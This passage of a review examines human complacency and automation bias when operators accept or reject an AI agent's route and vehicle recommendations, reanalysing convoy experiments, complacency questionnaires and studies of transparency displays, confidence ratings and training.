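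The published figures also contain small inconsistencies. In the no-reason condition of the first experiment, the two kinds of error add up to 4.10, but the group's average score of 14.10 out of 18 implies 3.90. The average of 1.14 in the reason condition is also impossible, because whole-number counts from 20 people must average to a multiple of 0.05. These inconsistencies are too small to change the general pattern.

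### Which group made the costlier mistakes?

The no-reason group did better in the second experiment only if an incorrect acceptance is more than about 1.3 times as serious as an incorrect rejection. Over three missions, the first experiment's group averaged 3.25 incorrect acceptances and 0.85 incorrect rejections, while the second's averaged 1.00 and 3.75. The later group therefore made 2.25 fewer incorrect acceptances but 2.90 more incorrect rejections, and 2.90 / 2.25 is about 1.3.

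The table shows the total costs for several ratios, counting one incorrect rejection as one unit.

| Cost of an incorrect acceptance | Exp. 1: no reason | Exp. 2: no reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 1.3 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 10.6 | 6.8 |

If needless detours do little harm compared with hazards, the mistakes of the group that accepted too much were far less harmful overall. That group also does slightly better if the two errors are equally bad. The second group does better only if an incorrect acceptance is more than about 1.3 times as bad as an incorrect rejection. The first group's published error counts add up to 0.2 more than its score implies, and removing the excess would raise that threshold to about 1.4.

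The comparison assumes that an incorrect acceptance is equally harmful in both experiments, which is doubtful. In the second, wrongly accepting the detour could expose the convoy to new hazards. That would increase the total harm from the second group's errors and make its performance look worse by comparison. But it would also give those operators a reason for their caution, so neither group's bias is clearly unreasonable.

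### A detour "at least as safe"

The strongest reason to doubt that participants in the first experiment were complacent is that Wright and colleagues told them the suggested path was at least as safe as the original. The map showed nothing about the detour that could contradict this, so as far as participants knew, only rejecting the suggestion could put the convoy in more danger.

For someone who cared only about safety, *A* was therefore zero. Under the acceptance rule, that person should accept every suggestion that has any chance of being right, and no check is worth any attention. An operator who understood the instruction this way could accept all six wrong detours without being complacent. When discussing the limits of their comparison, the researchers write that "there is no strong reason to reject the route" in the first experiment.

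This objection has good replies. Operators had to choose the correct route, which meant recognising and rejecting the agent's incorrect suggestions. According to Wright and colleagues, participants knew that the agent was not completely reliable, and they had all the information they needed to route the convoy without it. An operator who ignored that information was neglecting part of the job, even if nobody in the simulated convoy was at greater risk.

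The instruction was also the same for all three groups, so it can't by itself explain why people who saw a reason accepted about a third as many wrong detours as those who didn't. Most of the reason group evidently thought unnecessary detours were worth refusing. The instruction may still have mattered more in the no-reason condition, where people couldn't see why the agent proposed a detour and may have relied on the one thing they had been told about it.

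The objection therefore weakens the verdict on individual operators more than the comparison between groups. Showing a reason did change how people used the agent. But an incorrect acceptance in the first experiment could be a sensible precaution, and the experiment didn't give operators a way to tell when that precaution was excessive. Telling them how many minutes each detour would add, and how much delay the mission could tolerate, would have made the standard much clearer.

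### Scoring right and wrong advice separately

Researchers who study AI advice have run into the same problem with single scores. The field also uses many overlapping terms. A systematic review by Mehrotra and colleagues (2024), for example, covers appropriate reliance along with appropriate, warranted and justified trust. Several recent measures avoid part of the confusion by counting responses to right and wrong advice separately.

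In 2023, Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for experiments in which people make a decision alone, see the AI's advice and then decide again. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, out of those where the person was initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their answer, out of those where the person was initially right and the AI was wrong. Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse.

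The nearest equivalents in the convoy task are the shares of right suggestions accepted and wrong suggestions rejected. Without reasons, these were 93% and 46% in the first experiment, and 69% and 83% in the second. The second group rejected more wrong suggestions but accepted fewer right ones, a trade-off that the similar total scores of 14.1 and 13.2 out of 18 don't show. With reasons, the shares in the first experiment were 91% and 81%, so participants rejected much more of the bad advice while accepting almost as much of the good.

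However, the convoy figures don't measure the agent's influence in the way that Schemmer and colleagues intended, because nobody recorded what the operators would have done alone. If an operator had already decided to avoid a roadblock, accepting RoboLeader's detour was agreement, not reliance. Asking operators to choose a route before seeing the suggestion would separate the two, but it would also change the task by making them look at the evidence, which complacent operators fail to do.

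In 2024, Ziyang Guo and colleagues extended this separation by using decision theory to compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They divide the loss into one part from following the AI too often or too seldom and another from failing to tell when its advice is good. These correspond roughly to acceptance bias and discrimination. Unlike a pair of percentages, this approach requires the researcher to state what each outcome is worth.

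All of these measures describe people's decisions rather than how they checked. Identifying complacency also requires a record of which messages each person skipped and some estimate of whether reading them would have been worth the time.

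## Whether some operators are prone to complacency

In the no-reason condition of the first convoy experiment, some operators accepted every wrong detour and others accepted none, although all had the same display and instructions. Differences in complacency potential, the general tendency to monitor automation too little, may partly explain this variation.

A questionnaire that measured how prone people are to complacency could help an employer decide who should supervise a convoy. Researchers have developed two, and the convoy experiments used a version of the older one.

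### The 1993 questionnaire

Indramani Singh, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman published the Complacency Potential Rating Scale in 1993. According to Merritt and colleagues, the three collected 100 statements about automation, which four readers familiar with complacency cut to 16. People rate their agreement with each statement on a five-point scale. The statements cover questions about particular machines, such as whether automatic landing systems have made flying safer, whether CT scans give reliable diagnoses, and whether a cash machine is a safer place to deposit money than a human teller. They are mostly about whether automation is trustworthy rather than how closely a person would watch it.

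The original study sorted the items into four groups (confidence, reliance, trust and safety), using answers from 139 people. Merritt and colleagues tried to reproduce this structure with 475 people and the 12 items they could obtain. Neither four groups nor a single overall scale fitted the answers well. The items in three of the four groups were only weakly related, with internal consistencies of .34 to .39, whereas researchers usually want at least .70. The missing items may partly explain these results. Earlier studies often found that scores on the scale correlated with task performance or error detection, so it may still measure something useful.

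### The 2019 revision

Merritt and colleagues wrote ten new statements that don't mention particular machines. Many of them ask people to imagine having a lot to do, because complacency appears mainly when tasks compete for attention. The answers formed two groups of five:

- **Alleviating workload** covers willingness to hand work to automation, for example when life is busy.
- **Monitoring** covers attitudes to watching automation once it is running, such as whether constant monitoring is a waste of time. A high score means less inclination to monitor.

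Merritt and colleagues found these groups in one random half of the sample and confirmed them in the other. The two groups correlated so weakly that the researchers recommend treating them as separate scales. To test whether either scale predicted complacency, they asked the same participants how often they would monitor automation in five imagined situations, including riding in a self-driving car. The table shows the correlations.

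| | 1993 scale | Alleviating workload | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| General tendency to trust machines | .54 | .56 | .16 |
| High expectations of automation | .38 | .25 | .26 |
| Intended monitoring in imagined situations | −.08 | −.07 | −.38 |

Only the monitoring scale was clearly related to intended monitoring. The items and the correlation show that high scorers expected to monitor less, although one sentence in the article states the opposite. This is modest evidence, because people who had just said that watching automation was a waste of time were then asked how often they would watch it. Merritt and colleagues acknowledge that imagined behaviour can differ from real behaviour and recommend eye-tracking studies.

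*(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations* (2024) compared the revised scale with actual decisions, in a task modelled on the convoy experiments. Ninety people made 19 route choices online, each with a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI. Four recommendations were wrong because the reported disruption was not on the original route. People followed 46% of these on average, but neither part of the scale correlated significantly with how often they did so. A sample of 90 would very probably have revealed a correlation as strong as the one with imagined behaviour. However, this was not an entirely fair test of the scale, because participants had no competing task to draw their attention away.

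They also filled in the questionnaire after the task. Those who had seen reasons for the recommendations scored lower on complacency potential, at 3.17 out of 5 compared with 3.46, yet they followed more of the wrong recommendations. If the questionnaire measured a stable personal tendency, scores should not depend on which display someone had just used.

The more recent *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) tests the validity of an established questionnaire and a shorter version of it, but the questionnaire measures trust rather than complacency potential.

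### Results in the convoy experiments

Wright and colleagues gave participants an updated version of the 1993 scale before training, so the missions could not have influenced the answers. Totals could range from 16 to 80, and the researchers took higher totals to indicate greater complacency potential. They expected high scorers to make fewer correct rejections, trust RoboLeader more and have poorer situation awareness.

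Scores had no significant relationship with any of these in the first experiment, but had several in the second. The effect sizes below give the share of the variation between people that the questionnaire accounts for. R² comes from analyses that used the exact score, and ηp² from analyses that divided people into high and low scorers and also took account of the display condition.

| Outcome in experiment 2 | People with higher scores | Effect size | p |
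|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rejections | Made fewer | ηp² = .12 | .008 |
| Incorrect rejections | Made more | R² = .11 | .010 |
| Total correct route decisions | Made fewer | R² = .14 | .004 |
| Trust and usability ratings | Gave lower ratings | R² = .12 | .007 |
| Questions about the scenery | Did worse | ηp² = .07 | .047 |

The report lists the last effect size as .12, but calculating it from the reported test statistic gives .07. High scorers also tended to do worse at predicting the convoy's safety (r = −.25).

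### Over-reliance or difficulty with the task?

The high scorers made fewer correct rejections and therefore more incorrect acceptances, which is consistent with complacency. However, they didn't accept nearly all of RoboLeader's good suggestions or rate it as trustworthy, and someone who relies too much on it should do both.

| | Correct rejections | Incorrect rejections | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
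| Expected from over-reliance | Fewer | Fewer | Higher |
| Expected from distrust | More | More | Lower |
| Expected from difficulty with the task | Fewer | More | Higher or lower |
| High scorers in experiment 2 | Fewer | More | Lower |

Most of the link between the questionnaire and poor performance came from rejecting good detours. Based on the published regression slopes, people made about 2.8 fewer correct decisions out of 18 for every ten points higher they scored on the questionnaire. Incorrect rejections rose by 2.3, which leaves only about 0.5 for incorrect acceptances.

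The same slopes give a rough estimate of discrimination (d′) and acceptance bias. For two people ten points apart, one on either side of the average, d′ would be about 1.9 for the lower scorer and 1.0 for the higher scorer. Acceptance bias would be about +0.1 for the lower scorer and +0.2 for the higher scorer, which is slightly further towards rejecting. High scorers were worse at telling good suggestions from bad ones, but they did not lean towards accepting suggestions.

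Difficulty with the task fits this pattern best, but the questionnaire's scoring allows another explanation. Wright and colleagues report that answers ran from 1 (strong agreement) to 5 (strong disagreement) and that they reversed the scores for several negatively worded items. If the remaining statements praise automation, as the published examples do, a high total would mean a *less* favourable view of it.

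The averages somewhat support this suspicion. Convoy participants averaged about 2.5 points per item in the first experiment and 2.3 in the second, which would suggest that they were rather sceptical of automation. Merritt and colleagues' respondents averaged 3.56 on a scale where higher scores meant more trust in machines. Reversing the convoy scores gives 3.5 and 3.7, which are much closer to that figure, though this is not proof because the samples and items differed.

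If the scores are reversed, the "high complacency" group were sceptics, which would explain their lower trust and their refusal of good detours. But sceptics should also have caught more wrong detours, and this group caught fewer. Neither distrust alone nor over-reliance explains all three results.

### Memory, spatial ability and attention

If the questionnaire results reflect difficulty with the task, tests of relevant abilities should predict performance too. Wright and colleagues used four:

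- **Spatial visualisation.** People compared drawings of cubes and judged whether one could be a rotated view of the other.
- **Spatial orientation.** They saw an aircraft's heading on a map and worked out the compass direction of an object in the pilot's view.
- **Perceived attentional control.** They rated their own ability to focus and shift attention.
- **Working memory.** They remembered letters while judging whether sentences made sense.

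| Measure | Route decisions, exp. 1 | Route decisions, exp. 2 | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial visualisation | More correct (R² = .10) | No significant effect | Exp. 1: scenery (ηp² = .21), future safety (ηp² = .11) |
| Spatial orientation | No significant effect | More correct (ηp² = .08) | Exp. 2: reason for route (ηp² = .24) |
| Perceived attentional control | No significant effect | More correct, borderline (ηp² = .07, p = .051) | No significant effect |
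| Working memory | No significant effect | Fewer incorrect acceptances (R² = .08) | Exp. 2: reason for route (ηp² = .13), scenery (R² = .07) |

It makes sense that working memory would matter, since operators sometimes had to remember an all-clear message while answering another question. But the effect was small. Someone who remembered ten more letters, on a test where scores ranged from 10 to 54, would make about 0.3 fewer incorrect acceptances. People with high and low working memory also did not differ significantly in correct rejections, which measure the same decisions by how many the operator got right.

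Spatial orientation had a larger effect on understanding the reason for the route, possibly because the test, like the convoy task, involves matching a map to a view of the ground. The map in the second experiment also had more icons to interpret. Wright and colleagues had expected differences between people to be clearer in that experiment because the extra information would make the task harder.

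The researchers interpret the second experiment's results as evidence that automation bias comes partly from limited attention. The results fit that idea, but people with better memory or spatial skills would probably make better route decisions even without an agent. To show that these abilities protect against complacency in particular, someone would need to test the same people on the route task with and without RoboLeader's suggestions.

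No measure predicted route decisions in both experiments. The change in the map may explain this, but some of the results could also be due to sampling error.

### Median splits, many tests and small groups

For many of these analyses, Wright and colleagues split people at the median into high and low groups. This groups someone just above the median with the highest scorer but separates them from someone just below it. The median also depends on who took part. A person with a complacency score of 38 would count as low in the first experiment, where the median was 39.5, and as high in the second, where it was 37.

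Dividing scores this way discards information, which usually makes a real relationship harder to detect. Oddly, the result for correct rejections was significant after the split, but the slopes calculated from the exact scores imply only a weak relationship. Adjusting for the display condition may explain part of the discrepancy, but this finding, the one that most resembles complacency, seems to depend heavily on the method of analysis.

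The groups became very small when the researchers analyzed each display condition separately. In the reason condition of the second experiment, there were five low scorers and 15 high scorers. The low scorers made significantly more correct rejections. The report gives the difference as 1.37 standard deviations, but calculating it from the reported test statistic gives about 1.1. With so few people, the true difference could be anywhere from almost zero to about two standard deviations.

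Low scorers also did significantly better in the reason-plus-age condition, but not in the no-reason condition. However, the effect of complacency potential did not differ significantly between conditions, so the data don't establish Wright and colleagues' conclusion that it mattered only when the agent gave reasons. Even with ten low scorers and ten high scorers, the researchers would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between them only if it was about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large for a questionnaire.

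Random assignment also left the conditions in the second experiment unbalanced, with complacency scores averaging 39.1 in the reason condition and 35.0 in the no-reason condition. If the questionnaire predicts performance as strongly as the slope suggests, this difference would have reduced the reason group's correct decisions by about one per person, and could have hidden a small benefit of seeing reasons.

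The number of tests is also a problem. Each experiment included about 20 analyses comparing high and low scorers on some outcome. If none of the personal measures mattered, about one of these comparisons would still be significant by chance. The second experiment had five significant results, which are unlikely to all be due to chance, but it's hard to know which ones are real. A simple correction for 20 tests requires p to be below .0025. Only two results from the two experiments meet that standard, and neither involves complacency potential. One links spatial visualisation with awareness of the scenery, and the other links spatial orientation with understanding of the route.

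### Choosing operators by questionnaire

This evidence does not justify selecting operators by their complacency scores. Suppose an employer hired only from the better half of applicants on the 1993 scale, and the scale predicted route decisions as well as it did in the second experiment. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, about 62% of those hired would perform better than the median applicant, compared with 50% if the employer ignored the questionnaire. The 62% is probably too high, because small studies tend to overestimate the effects they find and the first experiment found nothing comparable. Most of the improvement would come from hiring people who refuse fewer good detours, which was not the employer's aim.

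The monitoring part of the revised scale fits the definition of complacency better, but it has not yet been shown to predict what people do. Applicants could also tell which answers an employer wanted, and someone hoping to supervise a convoy is unlikely to agree that monitoring automation is a waste of time. The volunteers in these studies had no such reason to appear vigilant, and Merritt and colleagues caution that professionals in high-stakes jobs may answer differently.

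A trial in the simulator would be a more direct test, because the employer could see whether applicants read command's messages and catch wrong suggestions while busy with other tasks. The trial would need to be long, because each convoy participant faced only six wrong suggestions in an hour and a half of missions, too few to tell reliably whether an operator was careless or unlucky.

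## Explanations, feedback and training as remedies

Besides selecting operators, an employer can change what the agent displays, prompt operators to check its advice, or train them differently. Any of these might lead operators to accept fewer wrong reroutes, but perhaps only by making them reject more reroutes, right or wrong, as the fuller map seems to have done in the second convoy experiment. A good remedy improves discrimination (d′), so that operators reject more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice.

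### Goals, reasons and projections

Much of the research on displays uses the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which came out of the US Army Research Laboratory. It sorts the information an agent can display into three levels, which roughly match Endsley's three parts of situation awareness:

1. **Goals and actions:** what the agent is trying to achieve and what it proposes to do.
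2. **Reasons:** why it proposes this.
3. **Projections:** what it expects to happen if the operator follows the advice, and how uncertain that is.

For a convoy, "take the detour" would be Level 1, "congestion ahead" Level 2, and "arrival six minutes late" Level 3. The reasons in the convoy experiments were Level 2 information, and none of the displays forecast what would happen on either road.

The levels describe what the information is about, not whether it can reveal a mistake. "Congestion ahead" is a Level 2 reason even if the crowd has left, and an operator can catch the error only by comparing that reason with command's message. A projection based on the same outdated map would also be wrong, and might look more convincing because it is more detailed.

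In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested all three levels of transparency with people directing a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Each person completed eight missions at each level. Three of the eight recommendations were wrong because the agent lacked outside information, such as new intelligence or the commander's intent. RoboLeader's mistakes in the convoy task had a similar cause.

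People made better decisions as the display showed more information. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review by Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), describes improvements in both correct acceptances and correct rejections, as better discrimination should produce. Response times and workload did not increase. However, each person saw only three wrong recommendations per level, and the Level 3 display added projections and uncertainty together, so it isn't clear which of them helped. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) found in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* that adding uncertainty to a display did not increase trust any further, but trust does not measure discrimination.

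### What a review of 17 experiments found

Van de Merwe and colleagues searched for experiments published between 2000 and January 2021 and found 17 that tested transparency in safety-critical work. In six of them, participants responded to an agent's proposals, as convoy operators do. Three of the six found that transparency helped people accept correct proposals and reject wrong ones, while one found no effect. None of the six found that it increased workload. Responses were faster with transparency in two experiments, slower in one and no different in another.

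Two of these experiments came close to testing route suggestions. In one, people acting as air traffic controllers accepted or rejected advice on keeping aircraft apart, and a more transparent display led to fewer conflicts between aircraft. In the other, airline pilots evaluated software's suggestions for where to divert flights, and they verified the suggestions less when the display was more transparent. They may have saved time because the display already showed what they would otherwise have looked up, or they may have become complacent because the explanation sounded convincing. Distinguishing these possibilities requires knowing whether the pilots still caught wrong suggestions.

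Where the information appears also seems to matter. Licensed nuclear plant operators did better when information about automated equipment appeared next to that equipment on their usual displays. When separate displays showed the activities of an agent running the whole plant, operators noticed fewer problems with the plant and verified less.

In their review, Van de Merwe and colleagues found no experiment in which transparency made decisions less accurate. But *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) cites a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which transparency lowered both correct rejections and d′. The review's evidence is also uneven, since 12 of its 17 experiments used people who weren't experts in the work and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176.

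### Choosing between two vehicles

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have run a series of experiments that measure the two kinds of error more precisely. Participants decide which of two uninhabited vehicles to send to search an area:

1. A map shows how long each vehicle would take, how easily others could discover it and how much fuel it would use. Lower scores are better.
2. A table shows how much each of these counts in the current mission, such as 45%, 45% and 10%.
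3. Conditions such as rain or traffic change a vehicle's scores if they lie on its path. The participant can ignore the others.
4. Software called the Recommender works out which vehicle is better and advises it as Plan A. The participant accepts this or chooses the other vehicle, Plan B.

The Recommender makes mistakes by leaving out a relevant condition or miscalculating its effect. For example, it might add only 10 minutes for bad weather that delays a vehicle by 14. The most detailed display has a bar for each score, with a symbol for every condition the Recommender included and the number it added or subtracted. People can find the mistake by comparing the bars with the map. The reasons in the convoy task didn't help people find mistakes in this way. Some of the Recommender's right advice also contained harmless errors, so finding an error wasn't enough to safely reject a plan.

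These experiments include many more decisions than the convoy task, with up to 50 wrong recommendations per person instead of six. However, they don't test route suggestions, because the paths are fixed and people choose only the vehicle. Most participants were students. Participants had no other task to do at the same time, and they found out after each mission whether the Recommender had been right.

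### Fewer needless rejections, but as many wrong acceptances

Three of the papers compare a less detailed display with the most detailed one:

- Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, gave 193 people one of the two displays. The Recommender was 65% reliable for some and 90% for others.
- Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) had 131 students use each display for 100 missions, with advice that was 75% reliable.
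- Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, had 73 students use both displays in the first of two experiments, with advice that was 80% reliable.

The table shows how the results changed from the less detailed display to the more detailed one.

| Study | Rejected right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Time for a correct decision | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
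| Gegoff and colleagues, 2023 | 12% → 6% | No significant change | 18.0 → 13.5 s | 57.6 → 53.0 (out of 100) |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024 | 14% → 9% | 28% → 27% | 11.7 → 10.7 s | 4.5 → 4.2 (out of 10) |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025, experiment 1 | 12% → 8% | No significant change | No significant change | Not measured separately |

The first row overstates how often people rejected correct advice because it also counts people who chose the right vehicle but misjudged whether the Recommender's information was accurate. For 2024, one summary table seems to swap the acceptance rates for the two displays, so the figures here come from the more detailed results.

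In the 2024 experiment, the more detailed display improved people's ability to tell right advice from wrong (d′ rose from 1.81 to 2.15), almost entirely by helping them accept right advice. They also leaned more towards accepting advice, with bias moving from −0.25 to −0.39. In the 2025 experiment, bias moved from −0.30 to −0.48 and d′ did not change significantly. The 2025 paper also pools six of the Western Australian experiments. Across those six, more detail improved d′, speed and workload, but people accepted wrong advice about as often as before.

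This is still an improvement whichever error is worse, because people made fewer of one and no more of the other. A convoy with such a display might drive into fewer hazards, but it would take just as many needless detours, the error that complacency is supposed to explain.

In the 2024 experiment, people chose the wrong vehicle about 17% of the time in 20 practice missions without the Recommender, and about 27% of the time when the Recommender gave wrong advice, even with its calculations on the screen. Some of the people who chose wrongly after wrong advice would probably have chosen correctly on their own. The comparison is rough because the practice came first and the Recommender's mistakes may have occurred in harder missions.

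One possible reason is that when the Recommender left out a condition, the only sign on the display was a missing symbol in the bar, which people may find harder to notice than a wrong number. People may also have used the bars to understand the recommendation without comparing them with the map. None of these experiments recorded where people looked, so they can't show which explanation is right.

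In the 2023 study, people with the less detailed display made more mistakes when the advice was right if the Recommender was 65% reliable than if it was 90% reliable. The more detailed display removed this difference. However, people who used it still accepted 35% of the wrong advice from the 90% reliable version, compared with 24% from the 65% reliable one. The extra detail doesn't seem to have caused this, because people with the less detailed display accepted a similar share, 33%, from the 90% reliable version. Each person using that version saw at most 12 wrong recommendations, so these figures are fairly imprecise.

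### Confidence ratings

An agent can also show how likely its advice is to be right. In the 2024 experiment, 67 of the 131 participants saw the Recommender's advice labeled "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They had learned that these labels meant a 90% or 60% chance of being right, which was accurate.

The ratings made no significant difference to either kind of error, d′, decision time or workload when the researchers compared people who had them with people who didn't. But people did respond to them:

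| | Somewhat confident | Highly confident |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice | 13% | 9% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 26% | 36% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Acceptance bias (c) | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Time for a correct decision | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |

The difference in d′ was not significant, so the ratings changed how often people agreed without helping them tell right advice from wrong. If the two errors are equally bad, people should have accepted the highly confident advice even more often, although the higher rate of wrong acceptances looks like automation bias. They chose the right vehicle in about 88% of those missions, but would have been right in 90% if they had accepted everything. Checking was much more useful when the Recommender was only somewhat confident. People were then right about 82% of the time, compared with 60% if they had accepted everything.

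Accurate confidence ratings could therefore help a busy operator decide which suggestions to check. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that the ratings may be more useful when people have other tasks, which this experiment did not test. They also warn that people would still rely on a rating when the software lacks important information. For example, RoboLeader could give a high confidence rating to the unnecessary detour at the convoy's third decision point.

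The paper contrasts its result with a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter, in which confidence information helped pilots avoid following wrong advice about ice on an aircraft. Low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by doing the opposite whenever confidence was low. Some reported doing this, but it also led them to reject correct advice. The benefit came from a change in how often pilots agreed with the advice, and it depended on low ratings marking advice that was usually wrong.

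### Making people look more carefully

If people overlook mistakes visible on the screen, one possible remedy is to get them to study the display more closely. The Western Australian researchers tried three ways of doing this: removing the recommendation, letting people choose when to see more detail, and warning them when their trust seemed inappropriate.

In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) had 142 students complete 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. The recommendations were right 82.5% of the time. Without recommendations, people may pay more attention to the other information because they have to decide for themselves.

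Removing the recommendations seems to have made people slightly more careful but less successful. They correctly judged whether the information was accurate 94% of the time without recommendations and 93% with them, a significant difference but one that amounts to less than one mission in 60. Without recommendations, they also chose the right vehicle less often (in 85% of missions, compared with 89%) and took longer (17.4 seconds, compared with 16.1). Workload did not differ. Removing recommendations would probably do more harm in a convoy, because the operator would have to plan the detour as well as decide whether it was needed.

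The same experiment gives a better idea of what extra information costs, because one group saw none:

| Information shown | Time for a correct decision | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the basic display | 14.2 s | 51.3 |
| Final scores only | 19.9 s | 59.3 |
| Final scores and how the software calculated them | 15.7 s | 52.9 |

People were faster when they saw the calculation than when they saw only the final scores, perhaps because those who saw only the scores had to work out the calculation themselves. But people were fastest with no extra information. A finding that a transparent display saves time may therefore depend on how poor the other display was.

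In both experiments in their 2025 paper on adaptable transparency, Tatasciore and colleagues let participants choose whether to see the detailed display, reasoning that people who ask for information are more likely to read it carefully. Participants chose it in 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second. Twelve people in the first experiment and 21 of the 88 in the second never chose it. In the first experiment, participants chose it more often for missions they had rated as difficult, but not for those where a mistake would cost them more of their bonus.

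Giving people this choice did not improve discrimination in either experiment. In the first, people also reported a higher workload when they had to choose. In the second, neither workload nor decision time increased significantly.

This approach would suit the convoy task poorly even if it worked better elsewhere, because people asked for details when a decision looked hard, and a wrong reroute can look easy. For example, an operator who had missed the all-clear before the convoy's third decision point would have no reason to ask for more information.

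*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested feedback on people's trust in a similar vehicle task. When participants' trust was inappropriate, they received a message to take their time and check the display carefully. People who received this feedback did not use the advice more accurately than those who didn't. A more transparent display improved accuracy, decision time and workload, but adding the feedback did not make the display more effective.

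The failure is understandable, because being told to check carefully doesn't help much if you don't know what you missed. More specific feedback might work better, such as a message that the last two wrong recommendations both left out a weather warning. Convoy operators may also be unable to slow down, since spending longer on one message leaves less time for the cameras.

### Explaining the aid beforehand

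An explanation can also come before the task, when it doesn't distract from the decisions. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested this with students steering a simulated ship to avoid a collision. Software called Caskade recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course. This advice is closer to a route suggestion than choosing a vehicle, although each participant had to avoid only one ship.

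Participants had learned a general rule that a ship should pass behind the other one, which usually meant turning right, but sometimes a left turn was better. In a 2020 study, Caskade did not take the rule into account, and people followed only 48% of its correct recommendations to turn left. For the first experiment in the new paper, the researchers added the rule to Caskade's calculations and told 72 students about this before they started. When Caskade recommended a left turn, the students had reason to think that other considerations outweighed the rule.

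| Advice followed | 2020 study | 2025 paper, experiment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations to turn left | 48% | 61% |
| Turn recommendations overall (correct ones only in 2025) | 66% | 72% |
| Wrong recommendations | 85% | 68% |

People followed more right advice and less wrong advice, which suggests they were better at distinguishing the two. But the two groups came from different studies, and the software's calculation changed along with the explanation. A fair test would give everyone the new software and explain it to a randomly chosen half.

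People also still could hardly tell right advice from wrong. They followed 72% of right advice and 68% of wrong advice, which gives a d′ of about 0.1. That estimate is imprecise because each person received only four wrong recommendations.

Pharmer and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether the explanation made the ships safer. They report an improvement in the discussion of the first experiment, but in the general discussion they say the distance between the ships was no greater than in the earlier study. They did not report workload or decision times, but a short explanation before the task should add little to either.

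For a convoy, explaining what the agent leaves out would be more useful than explaining everything it considers, which might mainly encourage people to accept its advice. An operator who knows that RoboLeader may not have received command's latest reports has a specific reason to check them before accepting a detour.

In a second experiment, 56 students used Caskade, and half of them saw a confidence rating with each recommendation. Those who saw ratings followed 76% of right advice and 61% of wrong advice, compared with 75% and 51% for those who didn't. Neither difference was significant. If anything, the ratings seem to have made students slightly worse at telling right advice from wrong, but with about 28 people in each group, the true effect on how often they followed wrong advice could be anywhere from a modest decrease to a large increase.

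The ratings themselves may explain why they didn't help:

| Difficulty | Recommendations that were right | Confidence shown |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 75–80% |
| Moderate | 73% | 70–74% |
| Difficult | 59% | 65–69% |

The ratings understated the reliability of the easy recommendations and overstated that of the difficult ones. A participant who saw 68% in one case and 76% in another might reasonably treat the two recommendations alike, although one had a substantial chance of being wrong and the other had none. Participants with and without ratings followed less advice as the situations became more difficult, so the ratings may also have added little to what they could already see.

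### Practice with an agent that fails

Seeing an agent make mistakes may affect operators more than being told that it makes them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008). In their experiment, 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with software that diagnosed faults and recommended how to deal with them. Some participants saw the software fail during training, while others did not.

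The researchers recorded which readings people looked up before accepting a diagnosis, and compared these with the readings needed to verify it. This measures complacency separately from the errors it may cause. Participants generally checked too little, but those who had seen failures during training checked more. People who followed a false diagnosis tended to check especially poorly, although some who checked too little still avoided the error.

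More checking should improve discrimination, because the same readings can confirm a right diagnosis or expose a wrong one. But the experiment had only 24 participants, so it is weak evidence of how many wrong decisions the training would prevent, and it did not involve routes. Besides the training itself, operators would need time for the additional checks, which could be a problem in a convoy, where they also have to watch for threats.

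Experiencing failures doesn't seem to be enough on its own to prevent complacency. Participants in the 2024 vehicle experiment accepted more than a quarter of the 50 wrong recommendations they received, even though they learned the truth after each mission. Training may help most when people would otherwise assume that the software is always right, but these participants and the convoy operators already knew that it made mistakes.

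Practice may also help people learn to use an explanation. In the second of the 2025 experiments on adaptable transparency, people who used the detailed display in the first 50 missions discriminated no better than those who used the simple one. In the last 50 missions, after 100 missions of practice, people who used the detailed display discriminated better than those who used the simple one. The convoy operators had a much more varied job and far less practice with the agent's advice, since each saw only 18 suggestions.

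Convoy training could show operators what evidence they missed when they made a mistake. After an operator accepted a wrong detour, an instructor could replay the last few minutes and point out the message that the road was clear. The exercise should also include correct detours that follow reports of new hazards, so that trainees learn to use the messages and not just to reject more suggestions.

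### Cues based on eye movements

Training can't ensure that an operator sees a particular message during a busy mission. In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) tested software that tracks the operator's gaze and draws attention to important changes the operator seems to have missed.

Twenty-five people, most of them cadets or students with military ties, acted as mission commanders protecting a convoy in hostile territory. They supervised three simulated operators, each controlling a drone that searched for missiles. An eye tracker recorded where they looked on the main map display. If they did not notice a critical change within three seconds, such as the loss of a drone or the convoy entering a missile's range, the display showed a warning message, a change of colour or a blinking box. No alert appeared if they were already looking at the right place.

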